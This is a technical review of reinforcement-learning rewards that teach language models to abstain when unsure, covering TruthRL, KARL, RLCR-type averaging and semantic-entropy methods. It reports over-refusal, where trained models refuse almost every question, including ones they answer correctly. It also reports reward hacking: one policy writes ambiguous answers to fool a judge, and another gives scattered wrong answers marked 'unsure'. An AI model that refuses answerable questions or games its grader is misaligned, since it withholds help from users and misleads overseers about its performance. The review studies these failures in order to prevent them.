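TruthRL cut wrong answers by 24 points compared with the untrained model. About 16 of those points became refusals and 8 became right answers. Compared with the model trained on the two-way reward, its accuracy was 3.7 points lower and its error rate was 20.1 points lower. If those two models differed only on the questions TruthRL refused, the other model got about 16% of those questions right, well below the 50% threshold.

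The gain in accuracy over the untrained model is not typical. These are averages over CRAG and three datasets that the models did not train on:

| Model | Untrained, right / wrong | Two-way, right / wrong | TruthRL, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama, no retrieval | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, retrieval | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
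| Llama, retrieval | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

Only Llama with retrieval became more accurate than it was before training. TruthRL always cut errors by more than half, but its accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than the two-way reward's. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, TruthRL gave more wrong answers than right ones in all four settings, so refusing every question would have earned a higher reward. Llama got 15.9% wrong and 15.0% right with retrieval, and 16.0% wrong and 8.2% right without it.

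The refusals seem to depend on the question. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, TruthRL raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6% and abstained on only 2.7%. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems, so it had apparently learned to refuse unfamiliar questions in general.

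Wei and colleagues also tried giving refusals a reward of 1 on questions where all 256 sampled answers had been wrong. This worsened the results on CRAG. They suggest that the labels went out of date as training changed which questions the model could answer.

### Raising and lowering the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of the reward for abstaining to see how sensitive the model is to it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did the same with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Both groups gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

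| Model and dataset | Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| | 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
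| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, at 51.6 against 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

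Qwen's accuracy fell gradually. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.3 lowered its accuracy by about 13 points and its error rate by 29 points. Granite changed abruptly from answering almost everything to refusing most questions. When it answered everything, it was right about 49% of the time, so with a break-even point of 50%, it would receive about the same reward for refusing everything. At an abstention reward of 0.3, it refused every question. Behaving as it did at a reward of 0 would have raised its average reward only from 0.30 to 0.32, so it had very little incentive to keep answering the questions it knew. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

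On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model almost never wrote "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then trained the model to imitate "I don't know" on a random 30% of the training questions before reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of −0.5, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. They report that this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, which is true relative to the untrained model, but accuracy was 31 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone. Even under the reward it was trained on, the abstaining model averaged −0.11, while the model that never abstained would have averaged 0.32.

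All of these models except Granite at the highest abstention reward still answered some questions. In other runs, models kept moving toward refusing nearly everything as training continued, which a later method called KARL tries to prevent.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies between uses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. A model that isn't told the penalty can't be best for every use unless it is always right. Stating the penalty lets one model guess freely in a quiz but answer a medical question only when it is confident enough. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the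 stated threshold and otherwise abstains.

They tested four models on SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a 50% threshold raised every model's score under a penalty of 1, without any training. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

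Their earlier fix was to ask the model twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy on the ordinary test, but under the open rubric, which states the penalty, it improved the score at every penalty. At zero penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Their proposal also mainly changes tests, and a model still has to learn to respond to a stated threshold.

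In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train this directly. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct mathematics problems, each with a random threshold $t$ in the prompt and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The model learned to refuse more, but it refused about as often at a low threshold as at a high one. It even refused at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers had no penalty.

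Wu and colleagues blame the noise from constantly changing thresholds. GRPO may have added to the problem. If they kept its division by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty had no effect in any group that contained only wrong answers and refusals. Without the division, questions with the highest thresholds would have dominated training, because the penalty is 99 at a threshold of 99%.

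### Averaging over every threshold

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence $q$ and a program withheld the answer if $q$ was below the user's threshold. The user can then change the threshold without retraining the model. In training, each response is scored at every possible threshold, and the reward is the average of those scores.

To calculate that average, give each threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$, so that lenient thresholds count more than strict ones. An answer with confidence $q$ counts as given at every threshold up to $q$, and as an abstention worth 0 above it. If the answer is right, it earns 1 at each threshold where it counts, and the total is

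$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2.$$

If it is wrong, it pays the penalty $t/(1-t)$ at those thresholds, and the total is

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, since $1-(1-q)^2 = 2q-q^2$. Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward is therefore equivalent to testing the model at every stated penalty and averaging the results.

Wu and colleagues reach the same formula by weighting all thresholds equally and scaling the rewards to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The incentive is the same because these rewards equal the original ones multiplied by $2(1-t)$, plus an amount that doesn't depend on what the model does.

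The averaging also explains why RLCR only narrowly passes the test for a safe reward. An answer at zero confidence doesn't count at any threshold above 0, so it earns nothing whether it is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that with any non-negative weights, the averaged reward never favours misstating confidence or answering wrongly on purpose. They also prove that every reward with this property is such an average plus, at most, a constant and a fixed bonus for right answers.

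Wu and colleagues tried a second set of weights that emphasises the most lenient and the strictest thresholds. Up to a constant, the resulting reward is the correctness reward plus a log score, which has exactly the highest safe weight derived earlier.

### How well the trained model knew its limits

Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins. Their baseline was trained on correctness alone with PPO. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict reward, and its prediction at the end of an answer serves as another estimate of confidence.

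| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| RLCR-type reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Log-type reward | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Correctness reward, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

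The RLCR-type reward did not reduce accuracy, and the trained model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5's Brier score was barely better than the 0.22 it would have got by stating 68% confidence every time. But the comparison favours the small model, which was trained for this task, while GPT-5 was only prompted.

The critic had the lowest ECE and Brier score in the table, although nobody had trained the model to state its confidence. A developer who only needs an internal confidence score could use the critic as is. The critic did worse on unfamiliar material, with an ECE of 0.67 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.46 for the stated confidence.

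Wu and colleagues describe that 0.46 as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It matches Gemini's 0.45, but Grok 4 had 0.31 and GPT-5 had 0.10. The small model got only 5.8% of SimpleQA questions right, so an ECE of 0.46 means its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%. Training had cut ECE from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of the skill carried over from mathematics to factual questions. But the model remained badly overconfident, much like Damani and colleagues' RLCR model on the same dataset.

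### How often released models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests released models on AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 knowledge questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the two carry equal weight and the scoring matches TruthRL's reward.

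The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* describes this as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% when Google released it in late 2025, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The rate can change quickly between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3 Pro's successor had a rate 38 points lower. The figures don't show how the developers trained any of these models.

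A model can have a low rate without being useful, since refusing every question gives a rate of 0%. The rate can also be 100% for a model that few users would complain about, such as one that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines the two measures in the company's overall ranking, giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, replacing a refusal with a guess would raise the combined score only if the guess had better than about a two-thirds chance of being right. On this part of the ranking, at least, a developer would lose points by training the model to guess at everything.

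## Abstention training that ends in near-total refusal

When wrong answers are penalized, the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being correct is above the break-even point. But Che and colleagues show that training can instead produce a model that refuses almost every question, including those it would nearly always get right.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, and the model has a 25% chance of answering each correctly. The other 20% are easy, and its chance on those is 95%. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model breaks even on answering when its chance of being right is 82%.

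| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.355 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

A model that initially answers every question gains 2.355 points by learning to refuse in general, and only another 0.145 by learning to make an exception for easy questions. If the same parameters control refusal on every question, training on hard questions also makes the model more likely to refuse easy ones. The model could still learn the exception later, but by then it rarely answers, so it rarely receives the higher reward for answering an easy question.

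The KL penalty helps less than one might expect, because its gradient shrinks at the same rate as the reward's gradient as the policy approaches total refusal. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the frozen copy, which answers nearly everything.

To see why, let $s$ be the probability that the model answers a question, and let $v = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ be the log-odds, the quantity that training adjusts. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and an error costs $L$, answering earns $m = p - (1-p)L$ on average. The expected reward is $s\,m$, and raising $v$ changes $s$ at the rate $s(1-s)$. The slope of the KL divergence for this choice contains the same factor. If the frozen copy has log-odds $v_0$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the total push on $v$ is

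$$s(1-s)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

For an easy question, $m$ is 0.725. The reward's push toward answering is 0.18 when the model answers half the time, and 0.0007 when it answers once in a thousand. The gap $v - v_0$ grows only logarithmically as the model refuses more, which is too slow to offset the shrinking factor that multiplies it.

The KL penalty also does little to discourage total refusal. If the frozen copy answers 88% of the time and refuses the other 12%, a model that always refuses has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. With a typical weight of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points, far less than the 2.355 points the model gains by refusing.

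Computing the divergence in the other direction, as an average over the frozen copy's responses, would prevent near-total refusal, but standard training doesn't do this. The divergence would then grow without limit as the policy stops answering, and Che and colleagues show that this keeps the answer rate above a floor.

### When the collapse happens

Che and colleagues identify three conditions, and in their analysis removing any one of them prevents the collapse.

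Answering everything must lose points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below the break-even point. In the example that average is 39%, so any penalty above about 0.64 for a wrong answer is enough. This is common on hard questions. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in 2025, only three of more than 36 models scored above zero, with a penalty of just 1.

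The questions must also share one limited readout, meaning that the decision to answer depends on a few common parameters and a signal with a bounded range. If each question had its own log-odds, training would settle where the bracket above is zero, at $v = v_0 + m/\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the model would then almost always answer easy questions and almost always refuse hard ones, as the developer wanted. The bounded signal in a shared readout limits how far apart the log-odds for easy and hard questions can be.

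Finally, abstaining must be a discrete action. A refusal earns 0 whether or not the model knew the answer, so it doesn't show what an answer would have earned.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

In the example, the average reward climbs from −2.355 toward 0 as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the remaining shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the training time, so each halving takes about as long as all the training before it. A developer would see the reward rise steeply and then slowly level off toward zero, much as it would in a successful run. The ideal policy's average reward of 0.145 would be only slightly higher on the same plot. The failure is visible in coverage, especially on questions the model can answer.

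The collapse may not be permanent. The few answers the model still gives gradually shift toward easy questions, until answering earns more reward on average than abstaining and the model recovers. In simulations with a penalty of 4.5, a model that always takes its more likely option began answering again after about 33,000 units of training time in one setting, but in two others it still hadn't after ten million.

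### Ten steps to silence

To test this on a real model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. As in the example, 80% were questions the model usually got wrong, and 20% were questions it got right at least 90% of the time. They restricted the first token to two options, answer or refuse, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion couldn't be the cause.

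The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge.

A control run shows that the push toward refusal came from the reward on hard questions. The researchers removed that reward's effect and kept the KL penalty and the random choices the same. The median on easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repetitions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient on a fixed test batch was 0 and the KL penalty's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward's gradient in the control was 108.

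They ran the 7-billion-parameter version once. When offered the option to refuse, it initially answered only about half the questions it could answer, which made it more cautious than the theory's typical overconfident model. It still collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. At some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median recovered to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. In the control run, the probability rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to full answering.

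These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a full language model, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers chose the question mix to meet the first condition, and a model that writes refusals in its own words does not make the decision at a single token.

### GRPO turns any penalty into 1

GRPO's division adds a separate problem. As shown earlier, it cancels the size of the penalty when a model always gives the same answer to a question. Che and colleagues find that this also happens when the answers vary, once the model answers rarely enough.

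Suppose a group of eight contains seven refusals and one answer:

| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

In a group of $G$ responses, the advantage is always $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$, so the average push toward answering is proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is correct. This is positive when $p$ is above 50%, whatever the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers wants the model to refuse when $p$ is below 82%. When $p$ is 70%, answering loses 0.65 points on average, yet these updates make answering more likely.

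This happens only while the probability of answering is below about $1/G$. Above that, groups often contain several answers, and the penalty puts the threshold where the developer intended. For questions between 50% and 82%, training therefore makes answering less likely when it is common and more likely when it is rare. If the answer rate for each question could settle independently, it would end up on the order of $1/G$. The group size would then control how often the model answers these questions, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

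Che and colleagues checked this with a four-parameter decision layer on top of a frozen Qwen model. Below the crossover, the size of the penalty made no difference at any setting they tried. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the crossover moved by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. They didn't repeat the test by training a full model with GRPO.

Drawing more samples doesn't bring the model back from refusal either. When the model has a 0.1% chance of answering, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals and produce no update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until it finds mixed ones, so it needs proportionally more responses for each update. The reward therefore moves the model just as far toward refusal per response generated as under GRPO.

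### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL trained models with GRPO and an explicit refusal option, and they still answered many questions. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's penalty was 1, so GRPO did not change it. They also suggest that TruthRL's training data may not have met the first condition.

The second explanation fits only some of the runs. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents was right slightly more often than wrong on CRAG, so answering every question roughly broke even. Without documents, Llama got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong, and Qwen got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong. Answering every question therefore lost points for both models, but after training Llama refused only 45% of the questions and Qwen 66%. They had been losing at most a few tenths of a point per question, compared with about two points in the runs designed to collapse. This smaller loss may have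 given the models time to learn which questions to answer.

Pan and colleagues' runs with the same reward didn't collapse either, but they used only 656 CRAG questions and lasted 20 steps.

One TruthRL run did collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based grader, Llama answered 3.6% of questions wrong and almost none right, and refused the rest. They attribute the difference to the judge's finer-grained feedback. A simpler explanation is that a rule-based grader marks some right answers wrong because of their wording. That lowers the measured accuracy and can make answering earn less reward than refusing, even when it would earn more under correct grading.

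### KARL: a reward that depends on the group

A penalty of 1 can still lead to total refusal. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search-engine questions. Before training, the model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. Accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes, and at the smallest, 64 questions per update, the model soon refused everything and stopped learning.

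They trace this to the mix of responses in each group. Most of the groups that influenced refusal contained only wrong answers and refusals. In such a group, a refusal always has a positive advantage, so early training reinforces refusing long before the model has improved its answers.

KARL's reward depends on whether any of the eight responses in a group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The idea is that one right answer in eight shows the model has the knowledge.

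The rule encourages guessing. Suppose seven responses attempt a question, each with a chance $p$ of being right. An eighth that refuses earns 1 only if all seven fail, which has probability $(1-p)^7$. Before GRPO's division, refusing is better only when $p$ is below $(1-p)^7$, or about 20%. If the other seven all refuse, the break-even point returns to 50%. KARL therefore discourages refusal most while the model is still answering freely, which helps prevent the collapse but also rewards answers that are probably wrong.

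Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the plain correctness reward, which scores refusals and errors alike and so gives refusal no head start. The second uses the KARL reward throughout. These are the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
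| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL reward from the start | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| KARL, first stage on correctness alone | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

Models trained with KARL kept more right answers than those trained with TruthRL's reward but also made more errors, as KARL's lower break-even point would suggest. KARL scored higher on right answers minus wrong ones in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, where the model trained with TruthRL's reward refused 83% of questions but still scored 6.8 to KARL's 2.1.

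The last row shows the opposite failure. After a first stage that rewarded only correctness, the model had stopped writing "I don't know", so the second stage had no refusals to reinforce. Easy training data had nearly the same effect. When Gao and colleagues used questions the model already got right about 90% of the time, almost every group contained a right answer. The trained model refused only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

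The policy also learned an easier way to earn the reward when a judge model sorted responses into right, wrong and refused. It wrote ambiguous responses that could pass as right if they contained the correct answer and as uncertain if they didn't. The researchers prevented this by detecting refusals with string matching first and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

### Refusing only in use

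Che and colleagues propose taking refusal out of training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence, and the reward is the Brier score plus a correctness reward with the extra weight they recommend. When people later use the model, a program withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the Brier score's push on the stated confidence $q$ is $2(p - q)$, which doesn't shrink as $q$ approaches zero. If the model reports 0% on an answer with a 95% chance of being right, the upward push is 1.9, near its maximum of 2.

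The researchers compared the two approaches in a simulation with a penalty of 4.5, where half the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance. They varied how clearly the model's internal signal separated the two kinds of question.

| Internal signal | Best possible coverage | Trained to refuse | Confidence with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
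| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

With a penalty of 1, answering everything paid on average in this simulation, and neither approach collapsed.

The results on language models are less clear. In the runs described earlier, training to refuse had made Qwen2.5-1.5B refuse almost every question, whereas with this method its coverage rose from 47% to about 80%. But its final Brier score was about the same as if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, so the method avoided the collapse without showing much ability to pick out the wrong answers. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98% coverage, with few errors left for a threshold to catch.

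Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and their confidence scores came from a linear probe. Stating confidence as text would weaken the protection because, as with RLCR, training has little effect on values that the model rarely writes. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm, since models start out overconfident, with confidence far from 0%.

Independent evidence supports applying the threshold only when the model is in use. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to predict, at each token of a solution, whether the final answer would be right. Generation stops when the prediction falls below a chosen level, which also saves some of the computation spent on answers that would be withheld. On the OlympiadBench competition problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the probe stopped 90% of its attempts,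 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods they tried. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

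## Using semantic entropy in place of correct answers

The abstention rewards described so far all require a correct answer to grade against, and many questions have no answer key. A developer can instead check whether the model's own answers agree. If a model answers the same question differently each time, it is probably guessing, and the developer can train it to say "I don't know" to that question without looking up the answer.

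### Counting meanings

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree, as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do. Semantic entropy therefore measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. A program samples several answers to a question, and a second model compares them in pairs. If each answer implies the other, given the question, both go into the same group. With $M$ answers, of which $n_i$ fall in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

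$$SE = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{M}.$$

If ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning, the groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 to the semantic entropy, for a total of about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten answers differ in meaning, and 0 if they are identical, even if they are all wrong.

### Labels from disagreement

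Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used this measure to choose training targets. For each question, they sampled ten varied answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plus one standard answer with little randomness. If the entropy of the ten was above a threshold, the target was "I don't know the answer". Otherwise the target was the standard answer, whether or not it was correct. The model would learn to abstain on the question above if the threshold were 1, but to answer it if the threshold were 1.25.

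They tried nine thresholds and kept the one that did best on validation questions with known answers, so the method still needs a small set of correct answers.

To score the models, they introduced the Accuracy-Engagement Distance (AED). If a model gets $C$ questions right and $I$ wrong out of $N$, then

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N-C)^2}{2N^2}}.$$

This measure is the distance from a perfect model, so lower is better. A model that gets everything wrong scores 1, and one that abstains on every question scores 0.71. A model that answers every question scores 1 minus its accuracy, so abstaining on everything beats answering everything only if its accuracy is below 29%. The measure penalizes errors fairly lightly, since abstaining on one more question improves the score only if the answer had less than a 50% chance of being right, and this break-even point falls as the model abstains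 more.

The answer-key method in the table is R-Tuning, which here trains the model to abstain wherever its single answer was wrong.

| Test | Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama-3-70B | Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | Answer key | Entropy over exact strings | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, same dataset | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
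| Sentences, other datasets | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, other datasets | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

The reduction of up to 30.1% that Tjandra and colleagues advertise is relative to entropy over exact strings, which counts different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty. Relative to using the answer key, the reduction is 7% to 9%. The reduction also depends on a good model for grouping the answers. When DeBERTa, a much smaller model, grouped them, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on sentence-length answers.

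One reason that disagreement among a model's own answers can be a better training signal than correct answers is that R-Tuning judges each question by a single answer, so a lucky guess trains the model to keep answering that question. The comparison also favours semantic entropy, because its threshold could be chosen from nine options while R-Tuning used one fixed rule.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, compared the two kinds of training more fairly, at roughly equal coverage. Their label was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, which needs one answer instead of the ten used for semantic entropy. Before training, 44.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong. After training on the answer key, 14.9% were wrong, and after training on the model's own probabilities, 16.4% were, with 38% of questions answered.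 They found no detectable difference between the two kinds of training on any of six models, though they trained each only once.

### Judging each answer by its group

Semantic entropy gives each question one label, even if some of the sampled answers deserve more trust than others. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, score each response separately. Their method, FiSCoRe, uses GRPO with ten responses per question, each consisting of an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A response earns the confidence reward if it says "sure" and at least five of the ten share its meaning, or if it says "unsure" and fewer than five do. In the 5, 3 and 2 split, the responses in the group of five should say "sure" and the other five should say "unsure". When people use the model, a program treats "unsure" as an abstention.

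FiSCoRe still needs correct answers, because it adds a correctness reward with four times the weight of the confidence reward. When An and Xu removed the correctness reward, the model abstained on almost everything. It could earn the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". This is confidence reward hacking again, except that the model has to make its answers inconsistent with each other rather than wrong.

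They also drop every training question with a semantic entropy below 1. With ten samples, that excludes any question on which seven or more answers agree. "Sure" nearly always earns the reward on such questions, so training on them would teach the model to abstain too rarely. The responses also differ too little for the model to learn much from them under GRPO. But the filter also removes questions on which the model keeps repeating one wrong answer, so the correctness reward cannot correct those errors.

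An and Xu trained Llama3-8B on Pararel, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on three unfamiliar datasets. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly without abstaining, on Pararel and two of the unfamiliar datasets.

| Training | Pararel | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 68.4% | 65.3% |
| Imitation, labels from the answer key | 40.5% | 26.3% | 14.6% |
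| Imitation, labels from semantic entropy | 45.9% | 24.0% | 9.2% |
| GRPO, labels from semantic entropy | 35.1% | 47.3% | 46.4% |
| FiSCoRe | 59.4% | 61.7% | 52.4% |

On unfamiliar questions, imitation made the model abstain far too often with either kind of label, so the entropy labels didn't cause the problem. An and Xu attribute FiSCoRe's advantage to its finer signal. But FiSCoRe training also increased the number of Pararel questions the model answered correctly. Learning to abstain can't explain that increase, so part of the advantage must come from the correctness reward.

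### Making wrong answers disagree

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CSR, which trains a model so that agreement among its responses is a better sign that they are correct. It does not train the model to state its confidence. A correct response earns a reward equal to the share of other responses that agree with it, and an incorrect one earns the share that disagree. This calibration reward is added to the correctness reward with a weight of about 1, and both rewards need an answer key.

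Suppose five of eight responses are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Each right response agrees with four of the other seven and gets a calibration reward of 0.57, while each wrong one gets 1. The correctness reward is needed to put the right responses ahead, with a total of 1.57 against 1. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the calibration reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%.

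CSR can also train a model to stop repeating a wrong answer, but only if the model sometimes gives a different one. If seven responses give the same wrong answer and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, the eighth earns 1 and the others earn 0.14. If all eight give the same wrong answer, all earn 0 and GRPO makes no update.

After training, Yu and colleagues sample 16 answers and use $e^{-SE}$ as the confidence, which would be 0.36 for the 5, 3 and 2 split and 1 for identical answers. CSR lowered Llama's average ECE over four datasets from 0.17 to 0.11 and raised its average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. RLCR averaged an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.70 in the same tests. However, RLCR stated its confidence after a single answer, and it had trained with supporting paragraphs that the tests left out.

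### Ten samples in one number

Sampling ten or more answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so it would help if the model could state the resulting confidence after generating just one. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach this to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, after registering the plan and success criteria. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

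Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this measures accuracy over repeated attempts, not agreement among the answers, so it requires an answer key.

The plan avoided training on wrong answers by keeping only the 1,107 questions where the most frequent answer was right. Most of those questions had a target confidence of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% whatever the question. On new questions, its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping after that result.

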